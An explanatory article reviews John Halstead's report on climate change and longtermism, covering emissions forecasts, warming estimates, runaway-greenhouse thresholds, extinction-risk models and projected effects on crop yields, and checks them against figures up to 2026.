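# John Halstead's report "Climate Change and Longtermism" and its main claims

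## What is the report, and how much warming does it expect?

*Climate Change & Longtermism* is a report of more than 400 pages by the researcher John Halstead on how much climate change threatens humanity's long-term future. Halstead began it in 2021 as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He posted it in August 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Earlier, at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, he had contributed to a 2018 report on climate change and helped set up a fund that has moved millions of dollars to climate charities.

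The full text is on the book's website, under *Supplementary Materials*. That copy seems to date from June 2023, and its wording differs in places from the August 2022 summary. For example, the summary says "almost all" climate-economy models predict higher average living standards in the future, while the later copy says "most" do. The warming forecast is the same in both.

Halstead wrote for people who want to do as much good as they can and who treat the rest of the world's spending as fixed. He concludes that warming will do great harm, above all to poor countries near the equator that have emitted little, while average living standards keep rising. He thinks the physical effects of warming are very unlikely to cause human extinction (his models give a chance at or below about 1 in 100,000), and his best guess for the added risk through war is about as small. He therefore thinks an extra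 dollar or hour should go to the risks from engineered pandemics, advanced AI or nuclear war, which far fewer people work on.

### Longtermism and the discount rate

Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future, thousands of years ahead and beyond, is a key moral priority of our time. Halstead argues for it on the grounds that future lives matter as much as present ones, that there may be enormously many of them, and that what people do now can predictably change how those lives go. His evidence for the last claim is that carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. He expects seas to rise by about 75 centimetres this century on current policy, but by 10 metres over 10,000 years.

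One reason economists usually count a future climate loss as smaller than the same loss today is that people in the future will probably be richer, so the loss will hurt them less. Halstead accepts this logic but doubts that the people most at risk will be much richer when the damage arrives, since many African countries have grown slowly.

The other reason is "pure time preference", which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. The economist William Nordhaus used a rate of 1% a year in 2008. At that rate, one death now outweighs more than a hundred deaths in 500 years, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 500 times is about 145. Defenders of such rates point out that people's saving and spending show they are impatient. Halstead replies that people's impatience about their own welfare has no bearing on the weight they owe to somebody else's. A parent who squanders a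 child's inheritance at a theme park has not made the child's future matter less. This seems to answer the argument from impatience, but the argument from growth still applies wherever growth occurs. The choice of discount rate has large effects on policy. According to Halstead, it explains most of the gap between the British government's Stern Review, which favoured aggressive emissions cuts, and Nordhaus's more gradual approach.

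With no pure time preference, the losses that matter most are the ones that last: extinction, a collapse without recovery, a permanent change for the worse in human values, or very long stagnation. Halstead therefore pays close attention to the unlikely upper end of the warming range, where such outcomes would be easiest to imagine, as well as to the most likely figure.

### How Halstead built the report

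Halstead says he chose the topics in climate research that matter for the long term, read the literature on each, formed a view, sent the draft to reviewers, revised it and repeated the process. The report names 19 reviewers. Several study the physical climate, including Matthew Huber at Purdue, Dan Lunt at Bristol and Laura Jackson at the UK Met Office. Others work on permafrost and ecosystems, adaptation to rising seas, food policy, conservation, climate economics, armed conflict or geoengineering. A few came from effective altruist organisations, and one from the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Reviewers from outside effective altruism were paid, and most of the specialists read only the parts that matched their field. Halstead, rather than a journal editor, decided what to accept and when to publish, and critics soon objected to that.

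The argument depends on three estimates: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and what effects the warming will have. Each is uncertain, and an error in one carries into those that follow. If the emissions forecast is badly wrong, the later chapters on food, heat and war are based on the wrong amount of warming.

### Which emissions path?

Climate scientists use a standard set of emissions pathways, and the number in each pathway's name gives the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, the very high pathway, carbon dioxide emissions reach about 120 billion tonnes a year by 2100, compared with roughly 36 billion before the COVID pandemic. RCP4.5 is a medium-low pathway. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, doesn't assign probabilities to these pathways, so readers may treat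 the worst one as a prediction.

Halstead wants to estimate probabilities, so he uses the philosopher Stefan Schubert's distinction between predicting what will happen and warning about what will happen if nobody acts. Many published scenarios are warnings, including projections "on current policy", which assume that today's laws stay fixed for the rest of the century. Halstead therefore makes two forecasts. He thinks RCP4.5 is the most likely path if policy stays as it is, but he expects policy to tighten, so his actual prediction is between RCP4.5 and the lower RCP2.6.

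Part of Halstead's evidence against RCP8.5 is that models greatly underestimated how quickly solar power, the technology that competes most directly with coal, would get cheaper. He cites Way and colleagues (2021), who collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, the average projection implies a cost about 23% lower, while the actual rate implies one about 80% lower.

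RCP8.5 looks weakest in its assumptions about coal. It requires a rise in coal use per person far larger than China's after 2000. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) traced such projections to an assumption that coal gets cheaper as people mine more of it, which the historical record contradicts. In one leading model, coal plants cost a third as much as solar for the next thirty years, although solar was already cheaper. The version of RCP8.5 in newer models also requires average world income per person to reach $140,000 by 2100. Halstead finds it hard to believe that such a rich and inventive world would make almost no progress on clean energy, or would decline to pay for it.

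Emissions growth had also slowed by the time Halstead wrote, from 2.8% a year in the 2000s to about 1% a year between 2010 and 2019. In 32 countries, incomes had risen while emissions fell, even after counting the emissions from producing their imports. Countries responsible for 66% of carbon dioxide emissions had promised to reach net zero by 2050, and China by 2060. As Halstead was finishing the report, the US Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, and he cited it as an example of the stronger climate policy he expected.

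The nearest thing to a proper probability estimate came from the statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021). They split each country's emissions into three factors and multiplied them:

emissions = people × income per person × emissions per dollar of income

They then projected each factor forward from past trends, with random variation, and fed the results into climate models. Their median for 2100 was 2.8°C of warming, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.9°C. An earlier version, from 2017, had a median 0.4°C higher and an upper limit 1°C higher. Between the two versions, the chance of RCP8.5 fell from 1–5% to well below 1%. Halstead likes the simplicity of the approach but does not treat its results as settled. The approach ignores the tendency of richer countries to have fewer children, which probably pushes the estimate up, and it extends old trends in a period when clean technology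 may be breaking them. The estimates also changed a lot with only five more years of data, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the newer ones.

Halstead also doesn't think cheap solar alone will end emissions. Electricity accounts for only about 40% of emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and steel, cement, shipping and aviation are hard to electrify. Cherp and colleagues (2021) found that wind and solar growth was speeding up in only 5 of 27 countries, steady in 11 and stalling in the other 11, and that local politics held it back more than cost did. Still, Halstead's best guess is that the world will reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions between 2050 and 2080. He puts the chance of following RCP8.5 closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100.

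### From carbon to degrees

The best-known measure of the planet's response to carbon is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, once everything except the ice sheets has settled. Each doubling adds roughly the same warming, so an extra tonne in the air adds less as the total rises. For practical forecasts, Halstead prefers the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted, which is roughly constant. It stays that way because the oceans take up a smaller share of carbon and heat as emissions mount. More of each new tonne stays in the air, which offsets the weaker effect of each tonne there.

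The straight line makes a rough calculation possible. One GtC is a billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3.67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By Halstead's figures, people have emitted 464 GtC from fossil fuels and cement since 1750, and RCP4.5 adds 848 GtC between 2019 and 2100. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65°C of warming per 1,000 GtC. So:

(464 + 848) ÷ 1,000 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2°C

That is about half a degree below the 2.7°C that the IPCC gives for this pathway and Halstead adopts. The calculation ignores methane and other greenhouse gases, and the 464 GtC excludes carbon from deforestation and other land-use changes. Closing the gap with carbon dioxide alone would take roughly another 325 GtC, about 70% of all the fossil carbon burned to date, so the other gases must account for much of the gap.

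The world could stay on RCP4.5 without cutting emissions quickly. Spread over 82 years, 848 GtC averages a little over 10 GtC a year, about the rate of fossil fuel and cement emissions in 2018. Emissions would have to stop growing fairly soon and fall later in the century.

The climate's response to emissions is more uncertain than the arithmetic. The IPCC's likely range is 1.0 to 2.3°C of warming per 1,000 GtC, so the emissions behind the 2.2°C estimate above would likely cause between 1.3 and 3.0°C. That range is narrower than in the IPCC's previous report, and the change at the high end matters most to Halstead. In 2013–14 the IPCC's upper limit for equilibrium sensitivity (the 95th percentile) was around 6°C. In 2015 the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman used such figures and a higher emissions path to calculate an 11% chance of warming above 6°C.

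The upper limit then fell because scientists combined types of evidence they had previously assessed separately. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) brought together the temperature record since industrialisation, the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, and the climates of the distant past. If several partly independent lines of evidence each make a very high sensitivity unlikely, together they make it even less likely. Some of Weitzman's earlier results had also started from the assumption that every sensitivity within a broad range was equally probable, which gives extreme values too much weight before any evidence is considered. When Sherwood and colleagues tested how robust their conclusion was, they could raise the upper limit back to 6.9°C only by starting from that assumption and discarding all the evidence from physical processes.

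Halstead cautions that some researchers dispute that the uncertainty has shrunk, and that scientists studying complex systems have often been overconfident. He also notes that the analysis by Sherwood and colleagues stops at two doublings of carbon dioxide, around 1,100 parts per million. This limit matters for the worst-case scenarios but has little effect on the central forecast, in which the concentration reaches about 600 parts per million.

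Halstead's summary gives 2.7°C as the most likely warming by 2100 on current policy, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and a chance of 6°C "well below 1%". His second chapter instead gives a 5% chance of 3.5°C, probably because the two figures rest on different assumptions about emissions. The IPCC's 3.5°C assumes that emissions follow RCP4.5 exactly, whereas Liu and Raftery's upper limit of 3.9°C also allows for higher emissions, which makes it the better guide for someone worried about extreme warming.

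Neither source gives a probability for 6°C, so Halstead infers it from how far 6°C lies above those limits. As a rough check, a skewed bell curve (a lognormal) fitted to Liu and Raftery's median and upper limit gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The exact number is unreliable because it depends on the shape of the curve, but it is low enough to support the claim of "well below 1%", unless the models share an error that makes all their projections too low.

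### The forecast against newer figures

Four years later, estimates of warming on current policies are still close to 2.7°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' policies with their climate goals each year, and its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put warming on current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that drop. UNEP's 2026 edition, part of which the website Desdemona Despair reprinted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also gives 2.8°C. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, projects 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

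This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Climate Action Tracker was one of Halstead's own sources for RCP4.5. Its return to the same number shows that the outlook has held steady, but it isn't independent confirmation. The emissions data are better evidence. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), global greenhouse gas emissions were the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about level with 2024. They have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. UNEP also reports that solar and wind have continued to exceed even the most optimistic forecasts and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. These trends all fit RCP4.5 and don't look like the start of RCP8.5.

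Halstead's expectation that policy would strengthen has held up much less well. Climate Action Tracker judges that climate action worldwide has stalled for five years, with gains in some countries cancelling losses in others. Its estimate of warming under current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024 and dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 before returning to 2.7°C, as Beament (2026) notes in *World goes over climate cliff*. The tracker attributes the latest rise mostly to better data. It lists Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which Halstead had used as an example of progress, among the countries rolling back their climate policies. The tracker estimates that the American exit from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming, removes targets that would have lowered warming by 0.06 to 0.07°C. In November 2026 the annual UN climate talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact",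 as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

Halstead expected stronger policy to bring the most likely warming down to between 2 and 2.5°C, with an upper limit of around 3°C. In the tracker's other scenarios, warming reaches 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 and do nothing more, and UNEP's figure for national commitments is also 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). If governments also keep their binding long-term promises, warming reaches 2.1°C. Halstead's range runs from just below 2.1°C to just below 2.6°C, so to land within it governments would have to go beyond their near-term targets and keep at least some of their long-term pledges. Falling costs might provide some of the extra emissions cuts. Clean sources met all the growth in electricity demand in 2025, and global emissions may be close to a peak, according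 to the tracker. But the 2 to 2.5°C range now rests more on hope about the next two decades than on evidence from the last few years.

The delay so far has added little warming. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. The straight-line rule gives a similar figure of 0.08°C (five years at 10 GtC a year, times 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC), before counting land use and other gases. A five-year delay therefore increases the harm but doesn't make 6°C plausible again. Warming would rise far more if the climate's response to emissions were at the top of the IPCC's likely range, which would add about 0.85°C from carbon dioxide alone on the same emissions path. The UNEP and Climate Action Tracker updates are little help on that point because they track yearly changes in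 policy and emissions.

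## Could burning fossil fuels make the Earth uninhabitable?

Warming of 2.7°C would leave the planet habitable, so any argument that warming could cause extinction has to assume much higher emissions. Halstead estimates that if climate policy failed for centuries, people could release at most 3,000 GtC on top of the 464 GtC already emitted. Much of his argument that warming won't directly kill everyone depends on that limit.

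### How much carbon is there to burn?

Reserves are deposits that companies could profitably extract with today's prices and technology, and they contain about 900 GtC. Resources are deposits that nobody can exploit yet, or that geologists only think may exist. They contain about 12,360 GtC, 93% of it in coal. Some climate studies assume that all of this could be burned. Winkelmann and colleagues (2015), for example, modelled the release of up to 12,000 GtC and described this as the full range available.

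Halstead objects that much of this coal lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre underground. Miners typically recover about 80% of the coal in surface deposits and 50% in underground ones, but Rogner and colleagues (2012) thought 20% was realistic for the deep seams. Published estimates of recoverable fossil fuels range from 1,040 to 2,860 GtC, and Halstead rounds up to 3,000. He has little confidence in these figures. Steve Mohr, who produced some of them, told him they involve a lot of judgement calls.

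Reaching 3,000 GtC would probably require underground coal gasification. Operators drill into a coal seam, set it alight and draw off the resulting gas, including methane and hydrogen, through other wells. The idea dates from the 19th century, but trials have lasted only days or weeks. A Spanish pilot ended in an explosion, and several others contaminated groundwater for years. Halstead thinks that without this technology people could burn about another 1,200 GtC, with median warming of 3.5°C.

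If people burned all 3,000 GtC, Halstead calculates that the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.5°C. The straight-line rule gives only 5.7°C for carbon dioxide alone, so his figure seems to include warming from other gases. The rule is also less reliable at this level. The IPCC has only medium confidence in it between 1,500 and 3,000 GtC, and the worst case, at 3,464 GtC in total, is beyond that range.

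### Two ways to burn it all

Explosive economic growth is one way the world could burn 3,000 GtC within this century. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, they could speed up invention, including the invention of better AI. Halstead puts the chance of growth above 10% a year at more than 10%. He thinks such an economy very probably wouldn't burn that much carbon, because it could also invent cheap clean energy and would have far more money to pay for it. A hostile AI, or a government using AI to dominate its rivals, would have weapons that work faster than warming the climate.

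Halstead gives no probability for this route and leaves it out of his risk models, which could matter. If explosive growth had a 10% chance of happening and 1 in 10,000 of those worlds burned everything, the route would add a 1 in 100,000 risk of burning everything, five times his figure for the alternative.

That alternative is stalled decarbonisation, in which clean technology stops improving before it can replace fossil fuels in the industries that are hard to electrify. Regulation might hold back new technologies, as it did nuclear power in Europe and the United States. Research might slow as good ideas become harder to find and populations shrink, or a war between major powers might end cooperation on climate. But burning all the coal would require great advances in extraction. Halstead finds it implausible that coal gasification would succeed after a century of failure while better-funded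 clean technologies stopped improving.

Halstead puts the chance of this, over all time, at about 1 in 500,000. His estimate uses a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning everything if technology stagnates, which implies about a 1 in 500 chance of stagnation. A reviewer thought 1 in 100 was more plausible than 1 in 1,000. That change alone would raise his estimate to 1 in 50,000.

Halstead estimates that burning everything this way would take about 400 years, which leaves time to change course. He calculates that rich democracies could remove 900 GtC from the air over a century by spending 6% of their income on machines that capture carbon dioxide, lowering temperatures by about 1.4°C. He guesses that major powers would be more likely than not to fund a smaller programme once warming passed 4°C. But a world whose technology had stagnated would find such a programme harder to build and pay for.

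### Moist and runaway greenhouses

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which emits the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb some of that radiation and keep the surface warm. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Normally this warming levels off, because a hotter planet also radiates more heat to space.

In a moist greenhouse, the planet slowly loses its water. Today most water vapour freezes or condenses as it rises, so the upper atmosphere stays dry. In a hot enough climate, much more vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits the water molecules and the hydrogen escapes to space. The surface temperature can remain stable, and the oceans would take hundreds of millions of years to disappear. The standard threshold for a moist greenhouse is an average surface temperature of 67°C, compared with about 15°C today.

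A steam-filled atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat to space, however hot the surface gets. If a planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than this limit, it enters a runaway greenhouse and keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface has reached about 1,300°C. This probably happened on Venus.

Halstead cites several estimates of the carbon dioxide needed to trigger a moist or runaway greenhouse, in parts per million (ppm). The lowest he accepts comes from Ramirez and colleagues (2014), whose model came close to a runaway at 3,300ppm under what they called the most alarmist assumptions possible. Kasting and Ackerman (1986) put the threshold for a moist greenhouse slightly above 10,000ppm. Wolf and Toon (2015) found significant water loss only when the Sun was 19% brighter, which Halstead converts to about 140,000ppm. He concludes that a runaway needs at least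 3,000ppm, whereas burning all recoverable fossil fuels would produce about 1,600ppm.

A simple calculation tests that conclusion. Each 2.13 GtC adds 1ppm if it stays in the air, and the pre-industrial level was about 280ppm. So for all recoverable fuels:

(464 + 3,000) ÷ 2.13 + 280 ≈ 1,900ppm

The table repeats the calculation with other stores of carbon. The permafrost row uses 1,500 GtC because Halstead's figure of about 1,000 GtC covers only the top three metres of frozen ground. Methane ice (methane clathrate) is a frozen mix of water and methane found mostly under the seabed.

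| Carbon released, including past emissions | Concentration if all of it stayed in the air |
|---|---|
| All recoverable fossil fuels | 1,900ppm |
| The same, plus 1,500 GtC from permafrost | 2,600ppm |
| The same, plus 2,000 GtC from methane ice | 3,550ppm |
| 12,000 GtC of fossil fuels, with no permafrost or methane ice | 6,100ppm |

These figures are deliberately too high because they assume all the carbon stays in the air, when oceans and plants absorb much of it. The same method gives about 500ppm for emissions so far, compared with the actual level of 415ppm in Halstead's report. Even so, recoverable fuels and permafrost together would not reach 3,000ppm. With the full 12,000 GtC, the total would be about twice that level, so the safety margin depends heavily on how much coal is recoverable. Even under this method, people would have to extract about 43% of the world's fossil resources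 to reach 3,000ppm, which is more than double the recovery rate that Rogner and colleagues expected for deep coal.

A reader of the August 2022 version objected that 67°C is the temperature at which a moist greenhouse settles, and that the tipping point could come much sooner, perhaps after 10°C of warming. The jump might then take as little as 4 to 40 years. Halstead agreed that the passage needed revising, though he still thought the higher published estimate of the risk was too high. The June 2023 copy still gives 67°C as the threshold and doesn't distinguish the tipping point from the temperature at which the climate settles. It does address a study that seems to support the objection. Popp and colleagues (2016) found a jump to a moist greenhouse at only 1,500ppm, but they modelled a planet covered entirely by an ocean 50 metres deep, and Halstead's adjustment for the real Earth raises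 the figure to about 4,400ppm. He also acknowledges that the slow loss of water would not protect people, because heat and crop failure would kill them long before the oceans disappeared.

### Clouds, permafrost and methane

Halstead worries most about a feedback involving low clouds. Large decks of stratocumulus over the oceans reflect sunlight, and they persist by losing heat from their tops. More greenhouse gas in the air above them weakens that cooling. In a model by Schneider and colleagues (2019), the decks broke up above about 1,200ppm, adding 8°C of warming to the 5°C that would already have occurred.

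The model showed this happening within about a month, but its ocean warmed unrealistically fast, and the change would probably take years to decades. Different assumptions about air movement raise the threshold to between 1,400 and 2,200ppm. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels could therefore trigger the feedback, but the most likely path under current policy leads to only 550 to 600ppm by 2100. Scientists disagree about whether the effect is real, and the geological record can't settle the question because the best temperature data for the relevant period have only about one sample every 4,000 years.

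Halstead says in his summary that hundreds of millions of people might die if the clouds broke up. But in his chapter on tipping points he expects billions to starve, although he thinks farming would continue in some places and civilisation would survive, greatly diminished. The heat would last for tens of thousands of years and make it harder to recover from any other disaster.

Halstead finds permafrost much less alarming. The IPCC estimates that each degree of warming would release about 18 GtC from permafrost by 2100 (range 3 to 42 GtC). Under RCP4.5, that would add at most about 0.1°C. Under RCP8.5, permafrost could release more than 600 GtC between 2100 and 2300 at the upper end of the models, enough to add about another 1°C.

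Methane ice contains 1,500 to 2,000 GtC. Whiteman and colleagues (2013) warned that 50 billion tonnes of methane could escape from the Arctic seabed, possibly all at once, which would warm the planet by roughly 2°C within a decade. Most specialists reject this scenario. Bacteria would consume most of the methane before it reached the surface, and there is no sign of a large release when the last ice age ended. The IPCC still gives a 1 to 10% chance that methane ice will "substantially" warm the climate over the next few centuries, without specifying how much.

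Halstead also rejects the "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis of Steffen and colleagues (2018), in which 2°C of warming might trigger feedbacks that raise it to about 6°C. The feedbacks they list add only 0.47°C by 2100, and they don't explain what would cause the rest of the warming. Halstead, however, wrongly says that 100 GtC from a dying Amazon forest would add 0.017°C, when his own rule gives 0.17°C. The error matters little to the question of extinction, but it undermines his claim that Steffen and colleagues' estimate for the Amazon is too high.

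### What happened when the Earth was hotter?

About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, the planet was around 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the carbon dioxide concentration was about 2,300ppm. In the mid-Cretaceous, 90 million years ago, the planet was about 20°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Neither period ended in a runaway greenhouse. Halstead regards this as strong evidence that burning fossil fuels can't cause one, regardless of what climate models leave out.

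The Sun was dimmer then, which weakens the comparison a little. It brightens by 1% every 110 million years, and an extra 2% warms the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. After adjusting for this, 2,300ppm at the thermal maximum is equivalent to about 1,900ppm today, still above Halstead's worst case of 1,600ppm. The end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, is less reassuring because its 3,000ppm is equivalent to only about 1,400ppm today, although the planet did become about 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

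The worst mass extinction on record also happened at the end of the Permian, when about 90% of marine species died out. Other warming episodes before the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago, coincided with major extinctions too, but later ones did not. During the thermal maximum, the only known extinctions were among single-celled organisms on the seabed, while many mammals evolved to be about a third smaller.

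Halstead's explanation draws on the geologist Paul Wignall. Until about 175 million years ago, most land formed a single continent, Pangea, which removed carbon dioxide from the air inefficiently. Little rain reached its vast interior, so less carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater and reacted with rock. Its short coastline meant there was less shallow sea where limestone could form and store carbon. Plankton that bury carbon in their shells had only just evolved when Pangea began to break up.

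The volcanoes behind the Permian extinction released 30,000 to 40,000 GtC, at least ten times Halstead's worst case, along with toxic metals and gases that destroy ozone. Halstead thinks these other pollutants probably caused the extinctions on land. Wignall is less sure, because later eruptions should also have released ozone-destroying gases but didn't have the same result.

The most important difference between past and present warming is speed. During the thermal maximum, the Earth warmed by about 0.05°C per century, compared with roughly 2°C per century on RCP4.5. Halstead's best example of fast warming is the end of the last ice age, when parts of Greenland may have warmed by 10°C within decades and few plant species died out. But those jumps were regional and started from a colder climate. Many large mammals disappeared around that time, though he is more than 90% confident that human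 hunting was the main cause. The geological record is therefore good evidence against a runaway greenhouse, but much weaker evidence on whether a society that depends on farming could cope with rapid warming.

### From 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000

Halstead uses these pieces to build three rough models of direct extinction risk. Each multiplies the chance of very high emissions by the chance that those emissions would kill everyone. For the runaway greenhouse, he uses a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance if people burn all the fossil fuels, although he thinks this is too high. Another model assumes that about 10°C of warming would kill everyone. The last assumes that the cloud feedback would do so if it is real, and he gives that a 50% chance. He doubts both assumptions but makes them to be cautious. The final column shows each result if the emissions were ten times as likely, in line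 with the reviewer's objection.

| Route to extinction | Chance of the emissions | Chance of extinction if they occur | Halstead's result | With emissions ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| Rapid cloud feedback | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

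This is why Halstead says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time, although the cloud model with more likely emissions gives a higher risk.

There is a separate reason to think a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever passing 1,200ppm is too low. Halstead reads Liu and Raftery's forecast as giving a 1 to 5% chance of following RCP7, a high emissions pathway, until 2100. Even at 1%, the 1 in 100,000 estimate holds only if at most 1 in 1,000 of those worlds go on to pass 1,200ppm in later centuries. That might be right if coal becomes too hard to extract or clean energy takes over, but assuming so requires a lot of confidence about the 22nd century.

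The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020), for which Halstead did some of the climate research. Ord put the risk at 1 in 1,000 over the next 100 years, mainly, Halstead says, because of possible moist or runaway greenhouses. Halstead's runaway model would give that figure only if the chance of burning all the fuel within a century were 1 in 100, which is 5,000 times Halstead's estimate for all time. The philosopher David Thorstad has used the contrast to argue that writers on existential risk exaggerate it. But the estimates differ partly because Ord and Halstead make different allowances for being wrong, so better evidence on Halstead's part wouldn't fully explain the gap.

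Other critics agree that extinction is unlikely but think nobody can justify a risk estimate as low as 1 in 100,000, because the reasoning behind it might be mistaken. Some would put the total risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that Halstead's argument about emissions is badly wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of burning all fossil fuels in that case, then the overall chance of burning them all is at least 1 in 10,000, or 50 times his estimate. His runaway model would then give a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and his cloud model about 1 in 20,000.

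Halstead accepts that scientists can't completely rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, and says he doesn't know how to quantify that doubt. He replies that models could be wrong in the other direction too. Without carbon emissions, the world might enter another ice age, which would also threaten farming, so the two uncertainties may largely cancel out. This is unconvincing because people have already survived ice ages, and a source he cites finds no new ice age for 50,000 years if carbon dioxide stays above 300ppm.

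The geological record gives a better answer, at least for the warming that now looks likely. About 16 million years ago, carbon dioxide was at 400 to 600ppm, similar to the level expected in 2100 under current policy. The planet was 6 to 7°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and no mass extinction followed. A hidden error in the greenhouse models would therefore be most dangerous if emissions rose far above their expected path, so the direct risk depends mainly on how likely that is.

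## What would warming do to food, human heat exposure and the economy?

Warming could cause hunger and poverty long before it made the planet uninhabitable, and Halstead expects it to do so in poor countries. But he expects the average person in 2100 to eat better and earn more than the average person today, even after 4°C of warming. Most of the losses he cites are relative to a future without climate change, so a 20% loss of food doesn't mean people would have 20% less food than they do now.

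### Crop yields and food per person

Heat damages crops, dries out soil and makes farm work harder. Extra carbon dioxide partly offsets this because it speeds up photosynthesis and helps plants use water more efficiently. One review that Halstead cites found that each extra part per million raises yields by 0.06%, so an increase from 415 to about 575 ppm by 2100 would add roughly 10%. Farmers in cold countries would also get longer growing seasons.

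Zhao and colleagues (2017) estimated that, without the fertilizing effect of CO2 or any adaptation, each degree of warming would cut yields by 7.4% for maize, 6.0% for wheat, 3.2% for rice and 3.1% for soybeans. Halstead expects better technology to outweigh these losses. Crop yields have risen by more than 200% in the past 60 years, and he cites forecasts that they will rise another 25 to 150% by 2050. Van Dijk and colleagues (2021) reviewed projections of food demand and found that calories per person would rise by 2050 even with about 2.4°C of warming. In these projections, economic growth affected the number of hungry people much more than the climate did.

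That study and the other main food projections Halstead relies on stop at 2050, so his claim that food per person will "very probably" be higher at 4°C depends on yields continuing to rise after that. He thinks they could double over the next 80 years, though he accepts that progress might slow.

Farmers can also grow crops in new places or irrigate them. Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) found that shifts in where crops are grown explain about a sixth of the growth in world crop production since 1960, but most yield studies assume that each crop stays where it grows now. Farmers already irrigate about 35% of farmland in India and 60% in Bangladesh, so Halstead doubts that cost will prevent most countries from irrigating. It is hard to know where farmers will need to irrigate, because in many regions climate models' errors in reproducing past rainfall are larger than the changes they predict.

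*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Nath and colleagues, 2025) is the best newer test of adaptation. Earlier models had to assume how farmers would respond to warming. This study estimated their responses from harvest records in 12,658 regions, assuming that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions. Each degree of warming cut production of six staple crops by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. At 4°C the loss was 17.2%. Adaptation and rising incomes removed 34% of the losses by 2100 on a very high emissions pathway, but only 12% on a moderate one.

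A rough calculation shows what this means for Halstead's claim. Suppose the population grows by a quarter and the area of farmland stays the same. Without climate change, yields would have to rise by 25% to keep food per person at today's level. With a 17.2% loss, they would have to rise by 51%:

1.25 ÷ (1 − 0.172) ≈ 1.51

If yields doubled, people would still have about a third more food each than today, but if yields rose by only 50%, they would have slightly less than they do now. So the claim still holds given the new evidence, as long as farming keeps improving at roughly the rate Halstead expects.

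Hultgren and Nath also found the largest losses in today's rich breadbaskets, whereas Halstead expects the worst effects in the tropics. On the very high pathway, yields fall by up to 41% in those breadbaskets, compared with 28% in the poorest regions and about 18% in other low- and middle-income areas. Farmers in mild climates have had little reason to prepare for heat, while many in hot places have already done so. Halstead may still be right about who would go hungry, because rich countries can pay more for food. Cassava, which many poor families grow to feed themselves, loses about 40% of its yield in sub-Saharan Africa.

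The study gives mixed support to the idea that farming can move north. In Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*, co-author Solomon Hsiang names Canada, Russia and China as the winners. But the study projects that wheat yields will fall by 30 to 40% in all three, so any gains would have to come from other crops, higher prices or new farmland.

### Failed harvests, lethal heat and lost species

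A bad harvest in one country matters less if others can export food. Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) calculated the yearly chance that the four largest maize producers would all lose more than 10% of their production at once. It is close to zero today and rises to 86% at 4°C of warming. Halstead objects that the study measures these losses against today's yields and assumes no improvement in crops. If yields double by 2100, a bad harvest then could still be larger than a good harvest today.

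Larger average harvests don't rule out sudden shortages, because a larger population will have come to depend on them. Gaupp and colleagues (2019) offer better reassurance. They looked at bad growing conditions in all five major maize regions at once, which would go from happening once every 16 years to more than once every two years at 2°C of warming. But the combined loss would be about 20 million tonnes, or 2% of world production, which is less than the 56 million tonnes of maize that the United States alone lost in 1988.

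Halstead found no study of how extreme warming would have to be for farming to fail worldwide, so he made his own estimate. Major crops die after one to five days above roughly 42 to 47°C, and he sets the limit at 40°C to be cautious. He asks how much warming would push temperatures past that limit for eight months of the year, which would leave too little time to grow most crops. The five regions he considers produce 70% of the world's cereals.

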